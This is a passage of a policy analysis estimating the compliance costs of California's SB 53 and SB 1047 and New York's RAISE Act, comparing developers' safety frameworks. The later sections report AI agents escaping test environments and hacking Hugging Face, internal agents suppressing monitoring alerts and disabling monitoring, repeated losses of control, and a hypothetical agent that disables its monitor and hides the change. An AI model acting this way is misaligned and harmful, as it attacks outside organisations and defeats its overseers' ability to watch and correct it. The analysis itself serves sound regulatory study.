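Rinehart also asked why a company with effective safety protocols should have to keep its test records for five years. The requirement is probably meant to let a state investigating an accident see what the company knew beforehand. Storing the records costs little, but writing them clearly enough for an outsider to use could take many hours.

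Rinehart's article partly supports Bores. He pointed out that leading companies were already building content filters, human oversight and real-time monitoring, and concluded that the market was moving faster than the law. If so, developers may need to add little new safety work to comply, though they would still have to document their work in the form the state requires.

Bores was speaking for the developers, whose own view of the act may have depended on the version. The chapter amendment lowered the penalties and removed the ban on unsafe releases. It kept the 72-hour deadline that Anthropic had called too short in SB 1047, but applied it to a narrower set of incidents.

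### Why a company might oppose duties it already meets

Supporters of the bills saw a contradiction in the developers' position. Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth group Encode Justice, told the June 2024 hearing that technology companies were fighting SB 1047 although they had "already made similar commitments voluntarily". Wiener said he was only asking them to keep their word, according to Government Technology. But a company can have sensible reasons to oppose a law that requires what it already does voluntarily.

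One burden is having less freedom to change a safety policy. Anthropic described safety policies as "wet clay" in July 2024, when its own was less than a year old. Without a law, a developer that finds one of its tests useless can drop it the same day. SB 53 also allows this, but a large developer that makes a material change must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The justification might take only a few hours to write, but a developer may worry more about having to explain publicly why it relaxed a safeguard.

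A legal duty also makes mistakes more expensive. Suppose a large developer's framework promises outside testing before every release, and one team forgets to arrange it. Without the law, the company might have to apologise, but under SB 53 it could face a penalty of up to $1 million. It might respond by promising less in its next framework, which would reduce its legal risk but make the framework less useful.

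Under SB 1047, far more money was at stake. A developer could have faced a $100 million penalty for a $1 billion training run. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that penalty would have had an expected cost of $100,000, before any damages, which is about as much as some estimates of the paperwork's cost at ordinary wages. A developer that already tested its models carefully would still have had good reason to worry about this risk.

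Companies also consider what other states might do next. OpenAI's objection to a "patchwork of state laws" would apply even if California's duties cost it nothing, because another state could copy the law and add stricter requirements. The argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had supported comparable federal duties. Its letter endorses three bills in Congress that it describes as backing a federal AI safety institute, widening access to research resources and improving AI education. As described, none of them would have required a developer to write a safety plan or report an incident.

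Critics suggested less flattering motives. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told CalMatters that "liability is alien to tech" and was the companies' real worry. That is plausible, but Meta had openly raised its concern about liability. Wiener claimed that some in the industry opposed any regulation. OpenAI said it supported federal regulation, though the bills it endorsed give critics some reason to doubt how much regulation it wanted.

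Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, alleged that Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without approval, in violation of internal safety protocols. He didn't think a company under commercial pressure could be trusted to follow its own procedures. If he is right, some developers may have opposed the bills so they could ignore their own policies when following them became expensive.

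Supporters of regulation had interests too. Wiener and Bores wanted to pass their bills, and low costs made that easier. Anthropic, which openly argued for "a level playing field", had already paid for much of the work SB 53 required, so a law that made its competitors do the same could help it commercially.

Fortune (2024) reported a broader fear that a few large developers would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. That fear doesn't fit the debate over SB 1047 very well, since Transformer found that no big technology company had publicly supported the bill. Transformer also noted that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which campaigned against the bill on behalf of small companies, both owned stakes in OpenAI.

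Because of these interests, a statement is more credible when it doesn't help the speaker's case. OpenAI gained little by mentioning its existing practices in a letter opposing SB 1047, so the remark is probably sincere, if vague. Anthropic would have had to bear the burden it called feasible, which makes its judgement more credible than a similar claim from a legislator. But its view of what would be easy for OpenAI or Google deserves more caution, because Anthropic would not have had to pay their costs.

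OpenAI's letter opposing the legislation contains no estimate of compliance costs. An opponent with a large estimate would have had good reason to publish it, so the omission suggests that paperwork was not OpenAI's main concern, although it doesn't prove that the cost was small. A developer could work out much of the cost from its own time records, but publishing them would also show competitors and critics how much it spends on safety.

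## What developers were already doing before the laws took effect

By December 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI had each published a safety framework. All seven plausibly face SB 53's fullest duties, but companies rarely disclose how much computing power they use, so some may fall below the threshold. Most of the bills' other duties had weaker precedents, and a few had almost none.

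The best evidence on the frameworks is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve companies' frameworks and presented excerpts alongside the text of SB 53.

### The promises made in Seoul

Most of these documents stem from a promise made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to a UK government press release, each company would publish a framework explaining how it measured severe risks and which risks it would consider intolerable. In the most extreme cases, companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* also lists promises to protect unreleased model weights and to encourage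 outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities.

The companies had promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve (60%) that had published a framework by the end of 2025, months after the deadline. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework was for AI that runs on its devices.

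In June 2024, Senator Wiener told a committee that the large developers were doing or intended to do the safety evaluations SB 1047 would require. At that point, many only intended to do them. METR's first comparison of developers' safety policies, in August 2024, seems to have covered just three.

### The duties and the companies compared

In the table, "Yes" means a company's practice covered most of the duty by the end of 2025. "Partial" means the company did or promised something similar, but with a significant gap. "None found" means the published comparisons don't describe such a practice, though the company may have had one internally. The last three duties appear only in SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act.

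| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency report at release | Yes | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Incident reports to a government | Partial | None found | Partial | None found | None found | None found | Partial |
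| Summaries of risk from internal use | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | None found |
| Whistleblower channel | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | None found | None found | Partial |
| Outside audit | Partial | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Shutdown capability | Partial | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | Partial |
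| Bar on unsafe release | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

### Safety frameworks

SB 53 mostly made existing practice binding. METR looked for nine elements in seven companies' frameworks, and all seven had six of them: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on released models, conditions for stopping a deployment, accountability, and a process for updates. xAI lacked the other three, which were a commitment to halt development, a timetable for tests, and an effort to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Amazon lacked only the commitment to halt development.

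The companies still had to add some subjects to their safety frameworks. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, but Meta's Frontier AI Framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, while SB 53 also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. If adding a missing subject took a tenth of the time in the Claude estimate for a whole safety protocol, each one would take 40 to 60 hours.

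Yearly reviews of safety policies were also common. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon had each promised one, and Microsoft planned to discuss changes every six months. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and the second in October 2024, according to METR's *Published company policies*, then revised it twice more by May 2025. It promised to publish each new version before the changes took effect and to keep a log of the differences. SB 53 gives developers 30 days after a change to publish it but also requires a justification, which such a log may not provide.

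The frameworks weren't necessarily demanding. xAI's Risk Management Framework, as METR quotes it, allowed the company to release a system that was dishonest in just under half of the cases on a test called MASK. The system could also answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry, as long as it answered fewer than one in 20. SB 53 requires a developer to explain its thresholds but doesn't set a minimum standard, so lax and strict thresholds both satisfy this part of the law.

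In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, outside experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C for their safety frameworks, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI a D+. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rose to a C+, while Meta and xAI stayed at a D+. The institute did not grade Microsoft or Amazon.

These grades measure how well a company manages risk, which SB 53 largely leaves to the company. The panel included Sneha Revanur, whose organisation, Encode, sponsored SB 53. But the institute averaged the reviewers' grades, which limits any one person's influence, and METR's comparison shows a similar gap between xAI and the leading companies.

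### Transparency reports and late system cards

Most developers already published some information when they released a model, but the contents and timing varied. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports whenever it deployed a model. OpenAI promised to disclose the scope of its tests, the results for each risk category and its reasons for releasing the model, but only for "major deployments". Microsoft planned to publish each model's risk classification, and Amazon planned to include its safety evaluations in the documents it published at launch.

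Companies varied more in what they published than these promises suggest. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. It urged Meta and xAI to use their next model cards to publish the evaluations they had carried out. In December it was still asking Meta for more substantive disclosures. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that uneven model cards could make some models look safer than others merely because their developers had written more.

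Three widely reported cases from 2025 count most directly against the claim that developers already did this work:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. It had described the first release as experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later.

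SB 53 requires the report by the time of deployment, but Google's explanation might have helped it in some circumstances. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the July 2025 draft of SB 53 had an exception for giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A public release would be hard to fit into that exception, even if it were labeled "experimental." OpenAI's explanation would matter only if GPT-4.1 had used 10^26 operations or fewer, because the law's threshold is based on computing power, not on how advanced the company considers the model.

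These lapses add little to the estimate of writing time. Google and xAI eventually wrote the documents, so a legal deadline would mainly have forced them to finish sooner or release later. Holding a model back for six weeks would cost about $5.8 million at the $50 million a year in lost sales from the earlier illustration, well above SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. A company that cared only about money might publish late and risk the penalty, though it would also risk bad publicity and further enforcement.

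### Duties that needed a new procedure

Incident reporting had the weakest precedent among SB 53's main duties. Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model's capabilities required stronger protection than its second safety level, ASL-2, which could happen without any incident. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with authorities if a model posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. xAI said it might notify law enforcement of an imminent threat. None of these commitments, as METR quotes them, includes a deadline.

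Microsoft had channels for employees, customers and outsiders to report serious incidents to the company, and Amazon had procedures for escalating and fixing safety problems. Either company could use these to gather information for a report to California, but it would still have to decide who judges whether an event meets the legal definition, who sends the report, and how to meet the state's deadline.

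Some developers were already doing part of this work because of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU AI Act. The code has provisions on serious incidents and asks signatories to send European regulators an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. The Future of Life Institute urged Meta to sign the code but made no such request of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI. A company that had already built a reporting system for Europe could adapt it for California, so SB 53 would add less to its costs than to Meta's.

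Developers often already ran the tests needed to summarize the risks from internal use, though the summaries themselves were new. OpenAI's framework applied to AI agents used only inside the company if they were a substantial advance in capability. Google DeepMind assessed risks at several points during development, and Meta tested an early version of each model. Microsoft tested models during training and repeated its basic assessment at least every six months. The passages METR quotes include no promise by a company to regularly send the results to a government.

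SB 53 lets a developer propose its own reasonable schedule instead of sending assessment summaries every three months. If California accepted a six-month schedule, the developer would send two summaries a year instead of four. That would take 166 hours a year instead of 333, at the 83 hours per report implied by the Commerce Department's estimate for its own reporting rule. The summaries might contain little, because the law requires a summary of any assessment the developer makes but doesn't specify how thorough the assessment should be.

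In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the Future of Life Institute's index that had published its full whistleblowing policy. It did so after the press revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which prevent people from criticising a company. The campaign post *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral as companies without a public policy, but it relies on the institute's index, so it isn't separate confirmation. By December, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared more details with the institute, and Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon.

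SB 53 requires a working channel for anonymous reports inside the company but doesn't require the company to publish its policy, so an unpublished policy might be enough. Anthropic already had a way for staff to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously. Microsoft offered anonymity and protection from retaliation. xAI's framework mentioned employees' right to tell government agencies about imminent threats, but the passages METR quotes don't describe an anonymous internal channel.

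Even before SB 53, California employers could not prevent employees from reporting suspected violations of the law to the authorities, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 extends this protection to reports of catastrophic dangers that might not break any law. For a company such as Anthropic or Microsoft, the main additional work was probably to widen the scope of its reporting channel, tell the relevant employees about their rights, and send monthly updates to anyone who made a report.

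### Duties found only in the earlier bills

Anthropic had the closest precedent for an outside audit. It promised in its policy that a third party would review, about once a year, whether the company had followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic expected to adjust the list of procedures because nobody had done such a review before. The promised review closely resembles the audits in SB 53's July 2025 draft, which would have checked whether each developer followed its own protocols. SB 1047's broader audits would also have covered the duty of reasonable care.

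OpenAI promised to have third parties test a model or its safeguards when it thought a release warranted this and good testers were available. Such a test may find a dangerous capability that an audit would miss, but it doesn't establish whether the company has followed its own rules. Microsoft's framework was subject to internal audit and board oversight, but neither would have met a requirement for an outside auditor. The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's index recommended that Anthropic use more credibly independent evaluators and that xAI allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4.

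Companies' written commitments probably understate their ability to shut down models, since a developer that runs a model only on servers it controls can usually stop offering it. xAI said it might temporarily shut down a system if leaving it running would make a catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic planned exercises for safety emergencies, including pausing a training run and restricting access to a released model. It also said it would withdraw a model if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. SB 1047 would also have required developers to explain when they would use their shutdown capability, while the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would only have required them to disclose whether they had one.

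The bar on unsafe releases had the most widespread precedent of these three duties. METR found conditions for stopping a deployment in all seven companies' frameworks. Meta would not release a model at its "high" risk threshold, and Microsoft would pause development and deployment if it couldn't sufficiently reduce a risk. Amazon would hold a model back until it had added appropriate safeguards.

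But each company set its own threshold and decided whether its models had crossed it. OpenAI's leaders could accept any risk that remained after safeguards. Google DeepMind could conclude that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweighed the risks, even if its security fell short of the recommended level. Under SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act, a court could have disagreed with such a decision. For a company that already held back dangerous models, the main added cost would have been the risk of penalties.

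### Counting the duties and weighing them

The first five duties in the comparison table cover SB 53's main requirements. If only a "Yes" counts, Anthropic met two of them and every other company met one, so no company was already doing most of what the law requires. If "Partial" also counts, every company met at least three. Much of the disagreement about whether companies were already doing what the law requires therefore depends on whether a similar but incomplete practice is enough.

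The next table shows how many of each bill's duties each company met at least partly. For SB 1047, it counts the framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection, audit, shutdown capability and ban on unsafe release. For the first RAISE Act, it counts the framework, incident reports and ban on unsafe release. For the final RAISE Act, it counts the same duties as for SB 53, except that it leaves out the whistleblower channel and adds the disclosure statement, for which no precedent was found.

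| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (6 duties) | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| First RAISE Act (3 duties) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SB 53 (5 duties) | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Final RAISE Act (5 duties) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On this generous count, every company was already meeting most of the duties in SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act. Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were meeting most of those in SB 1047. The SB 1047 row is also too favourable, because it uses practice at the end of 2025, and fewer companies had frameworks when the legislature passed the bill in August 2024. The row also leaves out the bill's requirements for detailed test records and a yearly compliance statement.

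xAI's score shows how misleading a count can be. It partly met five of SB 1047's six duties, more than OpenAI or Google DeepMind, largely because its framework lists steps that it "may" take in an emergency. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI a D for risk assessment in December 2025, compared with a B for OpenAI and a C+ for Google DeepMind.

Weighting the duties by effort changes the answer again. For SB 53, the midpoints of Claude's first-year ranges are 675 hours for writing and publishing a framework, 125 for incident reports and 225 for employee protections. Quarterly summaries would add 333 hours, based on the Commerce Department's figure. If a developer released three models a year and spent 400 hours on each transparency report, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the total would be about 2,560 hours, with the framework and transparency reports accounting for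 73% of it.

Anthropic already did both, so it would have been doing about three-quarters of the work while fully meeting only two of the five duties. A company whose framework and system cards needed twice as much additional work would have been doing about half. These shares depend heavily on the 400-hour figure, and a developer with longer system cards would already have been doing an even larger share.

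SB 1047 also required testing. The $1 million testing programme in the earlier example would cost as much as almost 10,000 hours of work at a lawyer's wage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were probably already paying much of that cost by mid-2025, but Meta and xAI had published little evidence that they were.

Under SB 53, a company with a weak testing programme could comply at low cost by describing the programme accurately and following it, so the companies furthest behind on safety would not necessarily face the highest compliance costs.

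## What has happened since SB 53 took effect

SB 53's first year produced more public evidence about how the law works than about what it costs developers. In February 2026, six weeks after the law took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. By September, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked outside organisations, and it is unclear whether SB 53 required either company to report the attacks. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, but the claims reported in the news were based on older laws.

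### Frameworks and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

When SB 53 took effect on 1 January, the seven developers compared in the previous section had already published safety frameworks. From then on, any of them that counted as a large frontier developer had to cover the law's ten topics in its framework and follow what it had published. The cost of bringing a framework up to that standard depends partly on how much detail the state expects. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, still listed the level of detail among the choices California faced in carrying out the law.

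An early allegation under SB 53 was that OpenAI had not followed its own safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, believed OpenAI had violated the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the high-risk level, but the group saw no sign that OpenAI had added the safeguards before releasing it.

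OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model, which described when OpenAI considered the extra safeguards necessary.

The dispute therefore depends on how the model's safety report relates to OpenAI's framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework, and a statement in a safety report doesn't automatically amend it. OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days if it had changed its promise, but not if it was only explaining what the promise had always meant. OpenAI's admission that the wording was ambiguous makes the group's reading reasonable, but it also makes a deliberate breach harder to prove.

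Clearer wording would have been cheap. Ten hours of a lawyer's time would cost about $1,000 at the wage used earlier, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

### Confidential reports

Developers send their incident reports and summaries of internal risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The office was still setting up its system when the law took effect and had only interim contact details, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a February guide for companies' chief lawyers. The office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page now links to a secure portal for both kinds of report, but doesn't give the number received.

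A large developer on the default schedule would have sent about four summaries of internal risks during 2026. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether they are long technical documents or a few pages each.

The office will start publishing a report on critical safety incidents in 2027. CalMatters noted that the report will be anonymised, so readers won't learn which models were involved. A low number of incidents would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that little went wrong or that the legal definition excluded most of what went wrong.

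### Escaped agents and the reporting threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes similar incidents in which Anthropic's agents left their tests and carried out cyberattacks. It also explains that such events might not qualify as critical safety incidents under SB 53 because the law generally requires actual harm, such as an injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

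The Hugging Face attack doesn't seem to meet that condition. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes stolen credentials and access to the company's servers, but no injuries. The law's provision on models that deceive their developers might still apply. It exempts tests designed to produce such deception, but that exemption may not cover a test of hacking skill. Lawyers could disagree about whether the attack was reportable.

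In October, OpenAI disclosed a later incident in which agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were apparently doing real work, so OpenAI couldn't easily rely on the exemption for tests. It would still have had to decide whether the agents had deceived the company and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. Any report it filed would be confidential.

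The number of near misses could make reporting expensive if California lowered the threshold. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California says in its complaint that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The count comes from OpenAI's own reports, and not every case was a confirmed cyberattack.

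The Claude estimate for the RAISE Act included 100 to 150 hours for incident reporting in the first year, which would be less than two hours per report for 80 incidents. If each report took 20 hours, the total would be 1,600 hours, more than half of Rinehart's highest first-year estimate for all the act's duties.

Governor Newsom took a step towards lowering the threshold on 18 September, when he asked state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He also asked for recommendations on requiring outside safety evaluators, independent verification of frameworks and a kill switch. Together, these requirements would bring back much of the cost the legislature avoided by replacing SB 1047 with a narrower law.

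Senator Wiener said in February that audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Newsom himself asked for proposals seven months later. He also signed two laws in 2026 to verify, register and set standards for outside evaluators, though neither requires developers to hire them.

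Any audit requirement would now add less cost than it would have in 2024, because Anthropic and OpenAI both say they will accept third-party monitoring. But this voluntary work would save them little if their chosen evaluators didn't meet the state's standards and they had to hire a second set.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. News reports say he alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A breach of another statute can violate that law, but the reports don't mention SB 53 among the grounds.

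Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack, while assuring the public that it tested models under strict controls. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. He also alleges in his complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that its agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company.

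OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said the company had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

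The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control, each as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. It could also count violations differently, for example as one per misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which is probably the larger risk for the company.

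Judging by the reported claims, California could have brought this case without any frontier AI law, so OpenAI's costs in it are poor evidence of what SB 53 costs. The case lends some support to Wiener's 2024 argument that developers already faced liability for what their models did. It also weakens the idea that vetoing SB 1047 protected developers from court orders, since the Attorney General is seeking one under older law.

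### Evidence of spending and delay

The most useful evidence of cost would be a developer's own time records, or a figure in its financial filings or legislative testimony. The press coverage of the lawsuit, Newsom's order and New York's preparations described here includes no such figure. The legal guides to the two laws give no hours or dollar amounts either, but they show which staff a developer would need.

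The National Law Review's guide, *New York RAISE Act*, assigns the framework to designated managers and staff from model safety, engineering, security and legal teams. Corporate governance and finance staff would help with registration. This mix is further evidence that the privacy study's $56.40 an hour is too low for much of the work. The guide also advises companies to keep evidence of how their assessments affected their decisions, which takes time throughout the year, even when no document is due.

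The Mondaq guide advises companies to review their insurance against employment claims, because SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue and recover legal fees. The estimates of hours leave out this smaller expense, and higher premiums would be a continuing cost even if no employee ever sued. If an employee shows that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, which good records would help it do.

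Hiring is easier to see among policy specialists. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who criticised SB 1047 and later advised on the report, has moved to OpenAI. These moves don't show that a developer hired anyone to comply with SB 53, but they are consistent with OpenAI's warning in 2024 that governments would compete for a small number of experts.

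The coverage also contains no case in which a developer said SB 53 had delayed or prevented a release. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to its Mythos 5 model in June, but describes this as a federal suspension. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Neither event is evidence that SB 53's paperwork delayed a release.

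The release of GPT-5.3-Codex is weak evidence in the other direction. OpenAI released the model even though the company's framework was ambiguous about which safeguards the model needed. SB 53 gave the state no power to approve the model beforehand. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General enforce a ban on unsafe releases in court, which might have given OpenAI more reason to settle the question first.

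### Registration in New York

Developers now have their first firm dates under New York's RAISE Act. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, opened the portal and will run the law. In September 2026 Governor Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. He was DIGIT's first full-time employee.

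The main new document is the disclosure statement required by the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the act. The statement must include the company's trading names, its principal and New York office addresses, and three contacts. The ownership section will take some companies much longer than others, because privately held developers must list their 5% owners from the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer lists only owners of 50% or more.

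For a subsidiary of a public company, such as Google's parent Alphabet, the list of owners could be very short. A private company that has raised money several times would have to check five years of ownership records, including investors who hold shares through funds. Forty hours of a lawyer's time would cost about $4,000. The company would also have to file again after any material change, so a new investor with a 5% stake could require another filing before the regular two-year renewal.

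Ignoring the filing requirement would cost more. A company that failed to file for a year would owe $365,000, at $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the state's running costs. A state spokesperson wouldn't explain how New York would act against companies that failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that file. The list will show how many companies share the state's running costs, a number that was assumed in earlier calculations of the charge. It may also show whether any company on the edge of the legal definition considers itself a large frontier developer.

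The Department of Financial Services has issued guidance on how to file, but the National Law Review's guide mentions no proposed regulations or estimate of developers' costs. New York agencies generally have to describe the expected costs to regulated businesses when they propose a rule, so if the department uses its rulemaking power, it may have to publish an estimate of what at least some of the act's duties cost developers.

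Reviews of the frameworks could also add some work. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. If its researchers ask detailed questions, developers will need technical staff to answer them. The 2025 estimates of hours don't include this work.

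### One compliance programme for two states

A developer that already complies with SB 53 can reuse most of its documents in New York. The table separates the work both states require from the work New York adds.

| Duty | Work that serves both states | Separate work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | One document, if it has the detail New York requires | Answering questions from each state |
| Transparency report | One system card | Usually none |
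| Summaries of internal risks | The same assessments and most of the text | New York's filing dates and portal |
| Incident reports | Detection, investigation and most of the text | A faster first report for New York |
| Disclosure statement and state charge | None | New York only |
| Whistleblower channel and notices | None | California only |

One state's schedule for the summaries can affect costs in both. Under New York's current guidance, developers should submit a summary within 30 days of the end of each quarter. A developer needs DIGIT's agreement to use a different schedule in New York, but in California it only has to notify the state in writing. The first full quarter under New York's act ends on 31 March 2027, so its summary would be due by 30 April.

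If New York requires four summaries a year, a developer that sends California only two must still write four, so it saves little by sending California fewer. The simplest solution would be to use New York's dates in both states and send each nearly the same document.

Incident reports are harder to combine because the two deadlines differ in length and can start at different times. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the Mondaq guide lists "discover" among the terms the law leaves undefined.

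Suppose an AI agent working inside a company disables the software that monitors it and hides the change, materially raising the risk of a catastrophe. An engineer notices missing records on a Monday morning. By noon the safety team has enough evidence to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, but it can't confirm this until the following Monday.

New York's report is due at noon on Thursday, four days before the team finishes its investigation. If California treats the first Monday as the date of discovery, its report is due 15 days later, on a Tuesday. If discovery means confirmation, the report is due a week after that. Either date leaves time to send California a complete account, though a cautious company would use the earlier one.

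The engineers have to investigate an incident only once, and the same lawyers can apply both states' definitions. But for New York, the company needs people who can decide quickly whether the evidence supports a reasonable belief that one occurred. A weekly meeting between the safety and legal teams might be enough to meet California's deadline but not New York's. The National Law Review's guide recommends backup staff and a simulated incident to test the procedure.

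New York reduces the burden by letting companies amend their reports. The company could send a short report on Thursday, amend it after the investigation, and submit the amended version in California too. If the investigation and full report took 40 hours, the early report might take another six hours and the second submission another two. New York's requirements would then add eight hours, or 20%, to the work on that incident.

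Preparing for the shorter deadline costs money even in a year without incidents. Training four backup staff for five hours each and running a three-hour exercise for eight people would take 44 hours, or about $4,400 at a lawyer's wage. A company that already has security staff on call at night and on weekends might spend less. One without them might also have to pay people to be available, which could cost more than the training.

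Both states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours if there is imminent danger. One call might satisfy both states if the agency has jurisdiction, but Infobae notes that the call doesn't replace New York's 72-hour report.

This arrangement works well because the two laws define a critical safety incident similarly. If California adds more loss-of-control incidents to its definition, a developer will have to apply two definitions to the same event. It could report to both states whenever either requires a report, which would simplify the decision but send New York reports its law doesn't require.

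Illinois's SB 315 will add a third set of duties at the start of 2027. It resembles the California and New York laws but also requires independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers. Developers it covers would have to pay for the kind of audit that California and New York removed from their bills. If California later adopted a similar requirement and accepted the same auditor's work, the Illinois audit could reduce developers' costs there.

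### Federal override

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes the order as part of a growing conflict between the states and the federal government. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so Congress or the courts would have to act. In November 2026 New York was still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act on schedule, and on 17 November its Attorney General announced a unit dedicated to AI enforcement.

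A developer would gain little by waiting to see whether the federal government overrides the act. In the examples above, the ownership search and the incident training take 84 hours and cost about $8,500, less than nine days of penalties for not filing a disclosure statement.

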